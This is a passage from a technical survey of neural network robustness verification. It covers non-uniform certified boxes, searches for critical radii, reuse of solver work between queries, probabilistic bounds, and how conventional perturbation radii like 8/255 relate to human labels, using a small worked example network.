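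A violation at zero tolerance means that the sensitive attribute alone changes the decision. This happens in a two-input example from Ma and colleagues, where the first input is sensitive and ranges from 0 to 8. The output at (4, 0) is 0.2, a positive decision. When the second input may change by 1, they give (8, 1) as a counterexample, with an output of −0.6. But the output at (8, 0) is also −0.6, so the network is unfair at (4, 0) however small the tolerance.

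Tumlin and colleagues tested several tolerances on two networks trained on Adult. When only the sensitive attribute could change, they certified fairness for 89% of inputs on the smaller network and 87% on the larger one. At a tolerance of 0.05 on the other features, the figures were 69% and 71%, and at 0.10 they were 22% and 27%. Like certified accuracy, these figures are only lower bounds. They also can't be used to determine which tolerance is fair, since that depends on which differences between people ought to matter.

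### A separate range for every input

Robustness properties can also use separate tolerances. An L-infinity ball has a single radius for all inputs, so the nearest violation limits how far every input can change, even if most could change much further. A non-uniform neighbourhood instead gives each input its own lower and upper limit.

Suppose the small network's valid inputs lie between −2 and 2. It predicts class A wherever x2 and x1 + x2 are both positive. The largest square centred on (1, 0.5) that stays within class A has sides of length 1, but much larger rectangles fit. The table lists two, excluding any edge or corner where the scores tie.

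| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Sum of widths | Area | L2 norm of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 |
| −0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 4 | 3.75 | 2.92 |

In the first rectangle, lowering either lower limit would include an input that violates the property. The second lets x1 fall further by restricting how far x2 can fall. The two rectangles have the same total width, but the first has the larger area and the second has the larger L2 norm. The "largest robust neighbourhood" therefore depends on how size is measured.

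*VeNuS* (2022) describes a system that searches for such neighbourhoods, using a verifier to find the directions in which the current one can grow. On average, its neighbourhoods had 1.28 times the diameter of ε-balls, and they contained 10^407 times as many distinct images. The gain in images is so large because the number of images depends on the product of all the widths. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers, making every range 1.28 times as wide multiplies the volume by about 10^329. A larger gain in diameter can also come with a smaller gain in images. Compared with another non-uniform method, the gains were 2.49 times in diameter and 10^314 times in images.

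MaRVeL, a similar system described in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023), is more precise but slower than earlier methods. For a proposed box, an exact solver finds the inputs with the smallest margins. MaRVeL uses the gradient at those inputs to determine which limits can move outwards and which should move inwards. If the box contains a violation, MaRVeL returns to the last box it proved and restricts further growth towards the violation.

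MaRVeL produced boxes with an average diameter 5.1 times that of earlier non-uniform methods, but took 19.9 times as long. On a two-dimensional dataset, where a grid search can find the best box, MaRVeL reached 93% of the optimal average diameter, compared with at most 26% for the earlier methods.

A non-uniform box can show which pixels a network is sensitive to, because those pixels have narrow ranges. But the box's limits come from the network's own behaviour, so the proof doesn't show that the network meets a requirement set beforehand. Boxes are also harder to compare than critical radii in the same norm, because two networks can have boxes of equal size that cover different changes.

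### Boxes around sentence embeddings

Language models and text classifiers often represent a sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning. A radius around an embedding is hard to interpret because sentences are discrete. According to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), an ε-ball around an embedding may contain no embedding of another valid sentence. A proof for that ball may therefore cover only the original sentence.

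safeNLP, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for VNN-COMP 2026, uses boxes fitted to paraphrases instead of ε-cubes. In the simplest version, someone collects several rewordings of a sentence, computes their embeddings, and takes the smallest and largest value in each dimension as the limits of the box.

Suppose the small network classifies two-number embeddings. A sentence has the embedding (1, 0.5), and two paraphrases have (1.7, 0.6) and (1.4, 0.4). An ε-cube centred on the sentence needs a radius of 0.7 to include both paraphrases. This is above the critical radius of 0.5, so the property fails. The fitted box runs from 1 to 1.7 in x1 and from 0.4 to 0.6 in x2, and it contains all three embeddings. The margin is at least 0.8 throughout the box, so the network is robust there.

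The fitted box always contains several real sentences, but it is hard to know what else it contains. Some points may correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be a vector that no text produces. Other points could belong to sentences with a different meaning, for which keeping the same class would be wrong. A new paraphrase can also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't cover it. Adding more paraphrases makes the box larger, which makes this less likely but increases the risk of including sentences with a different meaning.

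*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses both kinds of region for values inside the language model GPT-2. By default, each sample's region is based on its own paraphrases, so the radius varies between samples. Further experiments give every sample the same radius, with settings from 0.01 to 0.5. A uniform radius makes the samples easier to compare, but a radius of 0.1, for example, could include all the paraphrases of one sentence and none of another's.

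## Searching for the largest radius that holds

A query checks one radius, but people often want the largest radius at which an input stays robust. Binary search can find it with far fewer queries than trying radii one by one from zero upwards. Local robustness changes from "holds" to "violated" only once as the radius grows, so each query halves the range left to search.

### Binary search

The search keeps track of two radii, low and high. A verifier has proved the property at low, and a counterexample exists at high, so the critical radius lies between them. The search then repeats these steps:

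1. Check the radius halfway between low and high.
2. If the property holds there, move low up to that radius. If it is violated, move high down to it.
3. Stop once the distance between low and high is within the required precision.

Throughout the search, the property is proved at low and violated at high. Step 2 preserves this invariant because it moves low only to a radius with a proof and high only to a radius with a counterexample.

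For the small network at (1, 0.5), low can start at 0, where the only permitted input is the original one, and high can start at 0.6, where (1, −0.1) is a counterexample.

| Query | Low | High | Radius checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | holds |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | holds |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.525 | violated |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.4875 | holds |
| 5 | 0.4875 | 0.525 | 0.50625 | violated |

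After five queries, the critical radius must lie between 0.4875 and 0.50625. Five more would narrow the range to less than 0.001.

The invariant has to be true at the start. If the true critical radius is 0.5 but high starts at an unchecked guess of 0.4, every query returns "holds", low rises towards 0.4, and the search ends with a critical radius of about 0.4. One extra query at the starting value of high prevents this.

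Elsaleh and colleagues speed up the search by lowering the upper bound, high, to the counterexample's distance from the original input. If the verifier checks 0.525 and returns the counterexample (1, −0.01), high becomes 0.51.

### When a query has no answer

An "unknown" result changes neither low nor high, so it gives the search no basis for choosing which half to keep. Suppose the tool for the small network combines interval bounds with an attack and cannot decide radii between 0.25 and 0.5. The first query, at 0.3, returns "unknown".

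The search now has two changes to find, from "holds" to "unknown" and from "unknown" to "violated". It can look for one on each side of 0.3:

- Below 0.3, the tool proves the property at 0.15 and 0.225 and returns "unknown" at 0.2625.
- Above 0.3, it returns "unknown" at 0.45, finds a counterexample at 0.525, and returns "unknown" at 0.4875.

After seven queries, low is 0.225 and high is 0.525. Further queries would move them towards 0.25 and 0.5 but no further, so a gap of at least 0.25 remains. Bosman and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the distance between the largest proved radius and the smallest violated one.

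A simpler approach is to treat "unknown" as "violated" and continue with smaller radii. Low is still a proved radius, but high is no longer a radius with a known counterexample. On the small network, this search would approach 0.25, a correct lower bound but only half the critical radius.

With a complete verifier, a gap is usually caused by a time or memory limit. After a timeout, Elsaleh and colleagues' procedure leaves both bounds unchanged and tries a different direction and step size. Bosman and colleagues record the largest proved radius as the result. If a verifier proves robustness at 0.003, times out at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds a counterexample at 0.009, the recorded radius is 0.003 and the verification gap is 0.006.

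### Checking several radii at once

Bosman and colleagues searched for the critical radii of many images to study their distribution. They used 12 fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits and the first 100 training and 100 test images of MNIST, leaving out images that a network misclassified. This gave 2,301 pairs of network and image. For each pair, they searched among 200 candidate radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query.

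Binary search needs at most 8 queries for 200 candidate radii if every query gets an answer. The change from "holds" to "violated" can fall in 201 places, including before the first candidate and after the last. Eight answers are enough to tell these places apart because they have 2^8 = 256 possible combinations, while seven have only 128.

The queries have to run one after another, however, and nobody knows in advance how long each will take. Bosman and colleagues therefore used k-binary search, which divides the range into k + 1 equal parts and checks the k radii at the dividing points in parallel. With k = 2 and a range from 0 to 0.6, the small network's first queries would be at 0.2 and 0.4.

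If the query at 0.4 finishes first with a proof, the property must also hold at 0.2, so the search cancels the query at 0.2. A counterexample at 0.2 would likewise make the query at 0.4 unnecessary. But a proof at 0.2 doesn't show whether the property holds at 0.4, so the query at 0.4 keeps running while the search starts another in the remaining range.

The table gives the costs per image, averaged over the 1,147 pairs that used training images.

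| Parallel queries (k) | Average queries | Most queries | Wall-clock time (s) | CPU time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 74 | 9,781 | 10,162 |
| 2 | 11.78 | 19 | 6,717 | 12,750 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 31 | 5,574 | 19,582 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 54 | 4,433 | 27,234 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 54 | 5,878 | 15,657 |

Ordinary binary search (k = 1) averaged 12.68 queries instead of 8, and one image needed 74. The extra queries come from missing answers. Across all five settings, 3,432 of the 107,495 queries timed out and another 6,205 ran out of memory, about 9% in total. The theory behind k-binary search allows at most one missing answer per search, but these searches averaged 1.68.

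With k = 2, the search took 31% less wall-clock time than with k = 1 and used 25% more CPU time. With k = 8, it took 55% less wall-clock time but used 2.7 times as much CPU time, because many queries ran for a while before another result made them unnecessary.

With 200 candidates, eight parallel queries can make the search at most about 2.7 times as fast as ordinary binary search, assuming all queries take equally long and get an answer. Binary search would need 8 rounds, two parallel queries would need 5, and eight would need 3. The measured speedup with eight was 2.2. Sixteen parallel queries were slower than eight, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to having less memory for each query.

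Every setting found the same radii, so k affected only the amount of computation. With k = 2, only 61 of the 2,301 searches left a radius undecided between the largest proved radius and the smallest violated one. The others located the critical radius to within one step of 0.002.

Although these networks were small, a search with k = 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per image. For larger networks, the same researchers used α,β-CROWN on GPUs. They returned to ordinary binary search for these networks because they had no practical way to cancel running queries.

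### Why queries near the critical radius cost most

A binary search moves towards the critical radius, where queries are usually hardest. Well below that radius, the smallest margin is large, so even loose bounds prove that the margin is positive. Just below the radius, the margin is close to zero, so the verifier needs very tight bounds and usually has to split the problem into many parts to get them.

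The small network shows how quickly this grows. Intervals can prove robustness at 0.4 if the verifier divides the range of x1 into five strips. In general, a strip of width w gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε − w on the margin, so w must be less than 1 − 2ε. The full range of x1 has width 2ε, so the number of strips must be greater than

2ε / (1 − 2ε)

The number of strips is 2, 10 and 40 for the three radii that the binary search proved (0.3, 0.45 and 0.4875), and 500 for a radius of 0.499. Each halving of the range adds only one query, but that query can take several times as much computation as the one before.

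Counterexamples are rare just above the critical radius. They fill about 8% of the small network's square at ε = 0.6 and 0.6% at ε = 0.50625. An attack on this network would still find them by lowering x2, but an attack on a large network could easily miss such a small region. The verifier then has to search for it exhaustively.

Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) report outcome counts for a search of this kind in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*. They checked ten images on three digit classifiers, first at 20 radii up to 0.4, then in steps of 0.002 from both sides of the point where the result changed, until a query timed out. Each query again had a one-hour limit.

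| Network | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 144 | 2 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 138 | 1 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 192 | 0 |

Of the 798 queries, 474 timed out, and the paper reports that this happened particularly where the verdict changes. The counts alone can't confirm this, because they cover the whole range of radii. They also depend on the solver. SYMPHONY, a general-purpose optimisation solver, doesn't run an attack first, and it timed out on most of the queries that the researchers expected to be violated. It found no counterexamples on the third network. A verifier that runs an attack first would probably settle many of the queries at large radii quickly, leaving the timeouts more concentrated around the critical radius.

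### Reusing work from other radii

Successive queries in a search differ only in the radius, yet most verifiers start each one from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues changed the Marabou verifier to keep conflicts from earlier queries. A conflict is a combination of ReLU states, on or off, for which the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists.

For example, suppose Marabou checks the small network at ε = 0.6 and first tries the case where the second ReLU is off. Then h2 is zero and h1 is at least 0.3, so class A leads and the case contains no counterexample. Marabou records the conflict "second ReLU off", moves on to the other case, and finds the counterexample (1, −0.1). When the search later checks ε = 0.45, Marabou can use the recorded conflict to skip the case where the second ReLU is off, which is half the problem.

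This reuse is sound only from larger to smaller radii, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. At ε = 1.1, the permitted input (−0.1, 0) turns both ReLUs off, and the scores tie at zero, which counts as a violation. A verifier that reused the conflict from ε = 0.6 would wrongly exclude this input. In a network where this input was the only counterexample, the verifier would produce a false proof.

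Each query therefore inherits conflicts only from earlier queries at larger radii. Binary search never tries a radius smaller than one it has already proved, so all the useful conflicts come from queries that found a counterexample or timed out. Even a query that timed out can help later ones, because every case it ruled out stays ruled out at smaller radii.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST test images with one fully connected network and a precision of 0.001. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of searches that finished in time rose from 160 to 185. This is a useful gain, but 815 searches still didn't finish. On average, a search recorded 107.4 conflicts and used inherited conflicts 8.2 times to discard a case or fix a ReLU's state.

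The same method helped more when the verifier repeatedly split a difficult input region into smaller ones, cutting the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Each part lies inside the region it came from, so the verifier can reuse every conflict found for that region. A search over radii sometimes moves to a larger radius, where conflicts found at smaller radii may not hold.

Warm-starting reuses more of the previous run. In their 2026 experiments, Bosman and colleagues express each query as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which ReLUs are on. Changing the radius changes only the constants in the input bounds, so the solver, SYMPHONY, can start from an earlier query's search tree and the extra constraints, called cuts, that it derived for that query.

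When both radii were provable, warm-starting reduced the average time on the three networks from 538 to 16 seconds, from 730 to 83, and from 503 to 21, a reduction of up to 97%. Starting from a proved radius also settled 170 queries that had previously timed out.

These pairs run from a smaller radius to a larger one, the only useful direction after a proof, because the property already holds at all smaller radii. However, Bosman and colleagues note that cuts and bounds from the smaller radius may no longer hold at the larger one, and that the solver may have to reopen parts of the tree it had closed. A proof at the larger radius is sound only if the solver rechecks whatever it reuses.

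When both radii were violated, warm-starting raised the average time from 142 to 731 seconds and slowed 116 of the 120 pairs, possibly because the solver can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so reusing an old search tree may only add work. The paper is inconsistent about whether these pairs ran from larger to smaller radii or the reverse, so it's unclear which direction is worse. However, warm-starting from a violated radius solved 21 queries that had previously timed out.

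It is unclear how much of the gain would remain in a leading verifier. SYMPHONY lacks the attacks and tight bounds that tools such as α,β-CROWN use, so the gain was measured against a slow baseline. Bosman and colleagues chose SYMPHONY because it is open source and its warm-starting method is documented.

### Optimising the radius directly

A solver can also find the critical radius in one run, by treating the radius as something to minimise. An ordinary query fixes ε and looks for any counterexample. Direct optimisation looks for the closest counterexample. For the small network, the problem is to minimise t subject to

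−t ≤ x1 − 1 ≤ t
−t ≤ x2 − 0.5 ≤ t
h2 ≥ h1

The smallest possible t is the critical radius. Each combination of ReLU states gives a linear problem with its own minimum:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Closest counterexample | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| off | on | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.75 |
| on | off | (0, 0) | 1 |
| off | off | (0, 0) | 1 |

The overall minimum is 0.5. At (0, 0) the inputs to both ReLUs are exactly zero, so either state is possible there.

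MIPVerify, a complete verifier, can find the largest radius that holds by solving a mixed-integer program. MarabouOpt is a version of Marabou adapted for the same purpose. According to Bosman and colleagues, the two are complementary, and MarabouOpt can solve more instances than MIPVerify on some benchmarks.

A single optimisation run avoids repeating work at each radius, but it is harder than one query because the optimiser has to prove that no closer counterexample exists, while a query at 0.6 can stop at the first one it finds. If the optimiser runs out of time, it can still report the closest counterexample found so far and a radius within which it has proved there are none. The distance to that counterexample and this radius bracket the critical radius, just as low and high do.

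Bosman and colleagues chose to search over separate queries because this approach works with any verifier. A direct optimiser limits the user to one solver and to the network layers and properties it supports.

### Exact answers for integer inputs

On a continuous scale, binary search can narrow the range containing the largest radius as far as the user likes, but not to a single value. It can find the exact value when inputs are integers, as in the quantised networks that *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) verifies. These networks store inputs, weights and intermediate values as integers to save memory and energy, so the radius is an integer too. If the property holds at radius 4 and fails at radius 5, the largest radius that holds is exactly 4.

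The small network illustrates this because its weights are already integers. If both inputs are measured in tenths, the reference input becomes (10, 5). At radius 4, x2 is at least 1 and class A leads. At radius 5, the input (10, 0) produces a tie. No integer radius lies between 4 and 5, so the search is finished.

For 8-bit inputs, the radius can be any whole number from 0 to 255. Eight answered queries are enough to find the largest radius that holds, assuming the network classifies the original input correctly.

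QVIP translates the whole network, including its rounding steps, into integer linear constraints. The translation is exact, so the solver can decide every query if it has enough time. Zhang and colleagues tested QVIP on networks with 858 to 894 neurons, where it handled radii of up to 30.

A radius proved for a quantised network applies only to that network. Quantisation can make a network more or less robust, so a radius proved for the original doesn't carry over, and users who deploy the quantised version need to search again.

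### Lower bounds from incomplete verifiers

For large networks, complete verification is often too slow, so researchers search with an incomplete verifier and report the largest radius at which it can prove the property. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) does this for transformers that classify the sentiment of film and restaurant reviews. The radius is the maximum L1 distance that the embedding of one word may move.

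The search tries a radius of 0.01 and doubles it until a proof fails, so it can start without a known violated radius. It then runs a binary search between the last success and the first failure. With plain intervals on the small network, the proofs would succeed at 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 and fail at 0.32. The binary search would approach 0.25 from below.

In this search, high is a radius at which the proof failed, but the network may still be robust there. An incomplete verifier's result can also change from "unknown" back to "holds" as the radius grows, so the search might miss a larger radius at which the verifier could prove the property. The search result is still a valid lower bound because the verifier proved the property at low.

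Transformers are hard to bound because their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. If two such values, q and k, each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k. Liu and colleagues' baseline, an earlier method, always uses the same one of these bounds, even when the other is much tighter. One version of their tool, BuFFeT, uses a simple rule to select between the two. Another adjusts a weighted mix of them, which is always a valid bound, to improve the final margin.

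On six-layer transformers, the rule increased the largest proved radius by a factor of up to 1.8 and the optimised mix by up to 3.6. The networks were the same in each comparison, so the whole increase comes from better proofs. The optimised mix is much slower, taking an average of 974 seconds for one of the six-layer models, compared with 11 for the baseline and 13 for the rule.

The factor of 3.6 also shows how far below the critical radius the baseline's result can be. The optimised result may be far below it too, but without a counterexample there is no upper bound on the critical radius. A successful attack at a larger radius would provide that bound.

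### Lower bounds that hold with a stated probability

Another way to prove larger radii is to accept a small chance of error. Linear bounding methods such as CROWN need a range of possible values for each neuron. Guaranteed ranges are often too wide, and the excess grows from layer to layer. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate the ranges instead. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the ball, records the lowest and highest value at each neuron, and widens the range slightly to allow for values the sample missed. It then computes linear bounds from these ranges in the usual way.

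In a worked example with two inputs and four hidden neurons, the true minimum of the output is −33. Plain intervals give a lower bound of −56, CROWN gives −42, and PT-LiRPA with 10,000 samples gives −34.9. In larger experiments, the certified radius from PT-LiRPA was up to 3.62 times that from guaranteed methods, at a stated confidence of at least 99%.

That confidence refers to the random sampling. The network is either robust at a given radius or not, and the 1% is the chance that the sample produced ranges that are too narrow. The weaker of the two guarantees that Marzari and colleagues consider is that the bounds are correct for at least a given fraction of the ball, such as 99.9%. This isn't enough to establish robustness against an attacker. At ε = 0.5005, counterexamples fill only about 0.05% of the small network's square, so they could all lie in the part that the guarantee leaves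 out.

The stronger guarantee covers every input in the ball. Its probability is at least

1 − 2mp

where m is the number of neurons and p is the chance of error allowed for each end of a neuron's range. With 1,000 neurons, a confidence of 99% requires p to be 0.000005. One of the paper's experiments, which measures how much the ranges have to be widened, uses p = 0.01 and describes the result as 99% confidence. By this formula, that setting guarantees nothing for a network with 50 or more neurons. A reader who wants to rely on a certified radius therefore has to check which p produced it.

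The amount of widening is also an estimate. PT-LiRPA calculates it from the most extreme values in the sample, using a statistical theory of how such extremes behave. If a neuron reaches unusual values only in a tiny part of the ball, the sample may miss them.

The risk of a false proof grows with the number of checks in a search. If a search makes ten checks and each has a 1% chance of a false proof, the chance of at least one false proof can be as high as 10%. The confidence reported for the final radius should account for this, for example by using a smaller p, the allowed chance of a false proof, in every check.

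### What each reported radius guarantees

Papers use terms such as "robustness radius" and "certified radius" for numbers with different guarantees. The last column gives examples for the small network, whose critical radius is 0.5.

| Source of the number | Guarantee | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest radius with a proof, complete verifier | ε* is at least this large | 0.4875 after five queries |
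| Largest radius with a proof, incomplete verifier | ε* is at least this large, but may be much larger | just under 0.25 with intervals |
| Distance to a counterexample | ε* is at most this large | 0.6 for (1, −0.1) |
| Finished direct optimisation | equal to ε*, within the solver's tolerance | 0.5 |
| Largest integer radius that holds | exact, but only for integer inputs | 4 tenths |
| Largest radius accepted by a probabilistic verifier | ε* is at least this large, with a stated probability | depends on the sample |
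| Largest radius at which an attack failed | none | any value below 0.5, or higher if the attack is weak |

A proved radius can safely be rounded only down, and the distance to a counterexample only up. If a search proves the small network robust at 0.4996, a paper that reports this as 0.50 claims robustness at a radius where a counterexample exists.

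## Where the chosen radius comes from

A search finds the largest radius at which a network is robust, but it doesn't determine how large a radius the network needs. Most papers skip the search and check one or two radii that the researchers chose beforehand, usually by copying them from earlier work. Researchers can also base the radius on what people see in an image, the errors an application has to tolerate, or what makes a good test for verifiers. The query at ε = 8/255 is the same whatever the reason for choosing that radius, but the conclusions that its result supports depend on the reason.

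### Conventional radii

The two best-known radii are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, both in the L-infinity norm. They go back to a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues on adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that MNIST's simplicity first led researchers to study small changes limited by a norm. Making MNIST networks more robust to such changes then became a standard benchmark.

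Researchers never settled on one radius for MNIST. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, list 0.1 as typical. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network already certified at 0.4. Verification papers often use much smaller values. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, checked MNIST networks at 0.03 and 0.05 to match VNN-COMP.

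The smaller radii suit networks that were not trained on attacked images. On the smallest of the three networks that Afzal and colleagues tested, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 294 of 993 images robust at a radius of 0.03, but only 96 at 0.05. At 0.3 it would presumably find a counterexample for almost every image.

The CIFAR-10 radius has been steadier. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues still used 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about images, tests radii of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 but also takes its main results from 8/255. In VNN-COMP 2026, one benchmark uses CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 and 8/255, and networks for TinyImageNet, a set of slightly larger photographs, at 1/255.

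Using the conventional radius makes results comparable. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classified 74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a standard set of attacks, against 71% for the best earlier network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The three-point gain is meaningful only because both tests used the same images, norm, radius and attacks. But repeated use doesn't make a radius suitable for a task, and this comparison doesn't show whether the radius used, 8/255, is too large or too small.

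### Keeping the true label

Local robustness makes sense as a requirement only if every input within ε of the original input has the same true label, so ε has to be smaller than the distance at which that label changes.

Suppose the small network should report class A when x2 is above 0.2 and class B otherwise. The true label of (1, 0.5) is then A, and it changes to B at a distance of 0.3. The network's output switches at x2 = 0, so its critical radius is still 0.5.

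| ε | Verdict | An input within ε | Network's class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | holds | (1, 0.3) | A | A |
| 0.4 | holds | (1, 0.15) | A | B |
| 0.6 | violated | (1, −0.1) | B | B |

At ε = 0.4, the verifier correctly reports that the network outputs A throughout the square, but this proves that the network misclassifies (1, 0.15). At ε = 0.6, the reported violation is an input that the network classifies correctly. Only radii below 0.3 test what the user cares about.

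For images, nobody has a formula for the true label. Researchers have instead measured how far apart the classes are, or asked people.

### Distance between classes

Yang and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. If the smallest such distance is 2r, any point within r of a training image is at least r away from every training image of another class. A classifier that assigns each point the class of its nearest training image therefore classifies every training image correctly and is robust on all of them up to radius r.

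The last column in the table is half the smallest distance, which is the largest radius that passes this test.

| Dataset | Typical ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

All four typical radii pass. The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few images, such as duplicates with two different labels. An MNIST radius of 0.3 would also pass, but 0.4 would not, because at least two training images with different labels are 0.737 apart. Their balls of radius 0.4 overlap, so no classifier can be robust on both.

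Yang and colleagues asked whether robustness must reduce accuracy, and their measurements are good evidence that it needn't on these images. The measurements are a much weaker test of whether ε is small enough, because they compare images in the dataset with each other and don't examine the points in between. In the small example, suppose the dataset contains (1, 0.5) with label A and (1, −1.5) with label B. These points are 2 apart, so any radius up to 1 would pass, although the true label changes at 0.3.

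Separation also doesn't ensure that a classifier can learn the classes from the examples it has. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class but even farther from the other images in its own. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, then misclassifies it.

### Changes that alter what people see

Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within ε that make people see a different digit. Their program took an MNIST test image, found the closest training image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also edited images by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of changed and unchanged digits. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

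| ε | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People hardly ever disagreed about the unchanged digits, so the new labels aren't due to careless answers. The rates are also lower limits, because a label-changing image may exist within ε even when an attempt fails to find one. At least a fifth of the digits tested can become another digit within a radius of 0.3, which passes the separation test.

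The certified network provably gives the original label for 87% of MNIST test images under every change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, it gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but 0.4 was the wrong radius to choose because changes of that size can alter the label people give an image.

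Reducing ε doesn't fully solve the problem, because the distance at which the label changes depends on the direction of the change. Tramèr and colleagues give examples of photographs where replacing the main object changes the image by the same L2 distance as adding random noise. Any radius that covers the noise also covers the new object, so excluding the object means leaving out noise that the network ought to ignore. They prove that constructing a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

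For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. That radius would have passed the separation test, because half the distance between CIFAR-10 classes is about 27/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect at the conventional radius of 8/255. In a small study, people viewed attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled the team's best network. The team estimates that people would classify about 90% of all attacked images correctly, and that the original label no longer fits the other 10%. In the team's formulas for how robustness grows with network size and training data, robustness also levels off near 90%.

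The benchmark marks answers against the original labels, so a network that agreed with people on every image would score about 90% at 8/255. To score 100%, it would have to disagree with people on about a tenth of the images. The best network's 74% is 26 points below a perfect score but about 16 points below human performance.

The attacked images came from a network trained to be robust, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that such images fool people more often than images made by attacking ordinary networks. This matters less for verification than it may seem, because a proof covers every image in the ball, however it was found. If an image within 8/255 of a picture of a horse looks like something else to people, proving robustness at that radius means proving that the network still classifies it as a horse.

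*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examines an attack on a defence for CIFAR-100. The original attack exceeded its stated radius and reduced accuracy to almost zero. When the attack stayed within 8/255, accuracy was above 20% in preliminary tests, and some of the successful attacks changed the class that a person would see. According to the note, such cases shouldn't automatically count as failures of the network.

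### Visible changes and changed labels

Papers often justify a radius by calling changes within it imperceptible. This is stricter than requiring the correct label to stay the same, since people can notice a change and still recognise the object.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a study in which volunteers tried to pick out altered photographs of faces. At 4/255 they were right 35% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three choices. At 8/255 the change is easier to see. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that showed 330 people an image at 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed image.

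*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* measures the change to an image with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where 0 means identical. At a radius of 8/255, the average score was 0.067. For comparison, cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it gave 0.074, and saving it as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. The paper therefore describes the change as small but does not claim it is invisible.

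These results concern particular kinds of image and attack. An 8/255 change spread over a large photograph may appear as faint noise without changing what the photograph shows, but on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image the same radius can make one animal look like another. A study that relies on people still seeing the same class after the change should test this on its own images.

### Whether an expert would accept the counterexample

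Afzal and colleagues asked how many of a verifier's counterexamples a domain expert would reject. In one of their examples, the verifier changed an image of a 0 so that the network classified it as a 6, but the changed image does look like a 6. They call this counterexample a false positive because the network's answer is reasonable.

No expert could label thousands of images, so a group of other networks was used instead. A label counted as reasonable if at least 3 of 9 networks predicted it for MNIST, or 4 of 13 for CIFAR-10. By this standard, 48 of 695 MNIST counterexamples (6.9%) and 12 of 615 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (2.0%) were false positives, based on one network per dataset at ε = 0.03.

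The researchers checked these counterexamples by hand. For MNIST, 13 of the 48 flagged as false positives were real errors, while 44 of the other 647 were false positives. The corrected total is 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. The same check raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 5.7%. In both datasets, the group of networks had missed more than half of the false positives.

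A false positive doesn't mean that the network is robust at that image, because a verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds and a worse one may exist nearby. Afzal and colleagues tested this by changing the property to allow any label that the group considers reasonable for the original image, so an image that could be a 4 or a 9 may get either label. On the same MNIST network, the number of images with violations fell only from 695 to 682, and proofs rose from 294 to 307.

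About one counterexample in nine was unconvincing, but accepting the reasonable labels changed the verdict for only 13 images. At these small radii, most of the network's violations are real. This result doesn't apply to MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where people see a different digit much more often.

### Radii from the application

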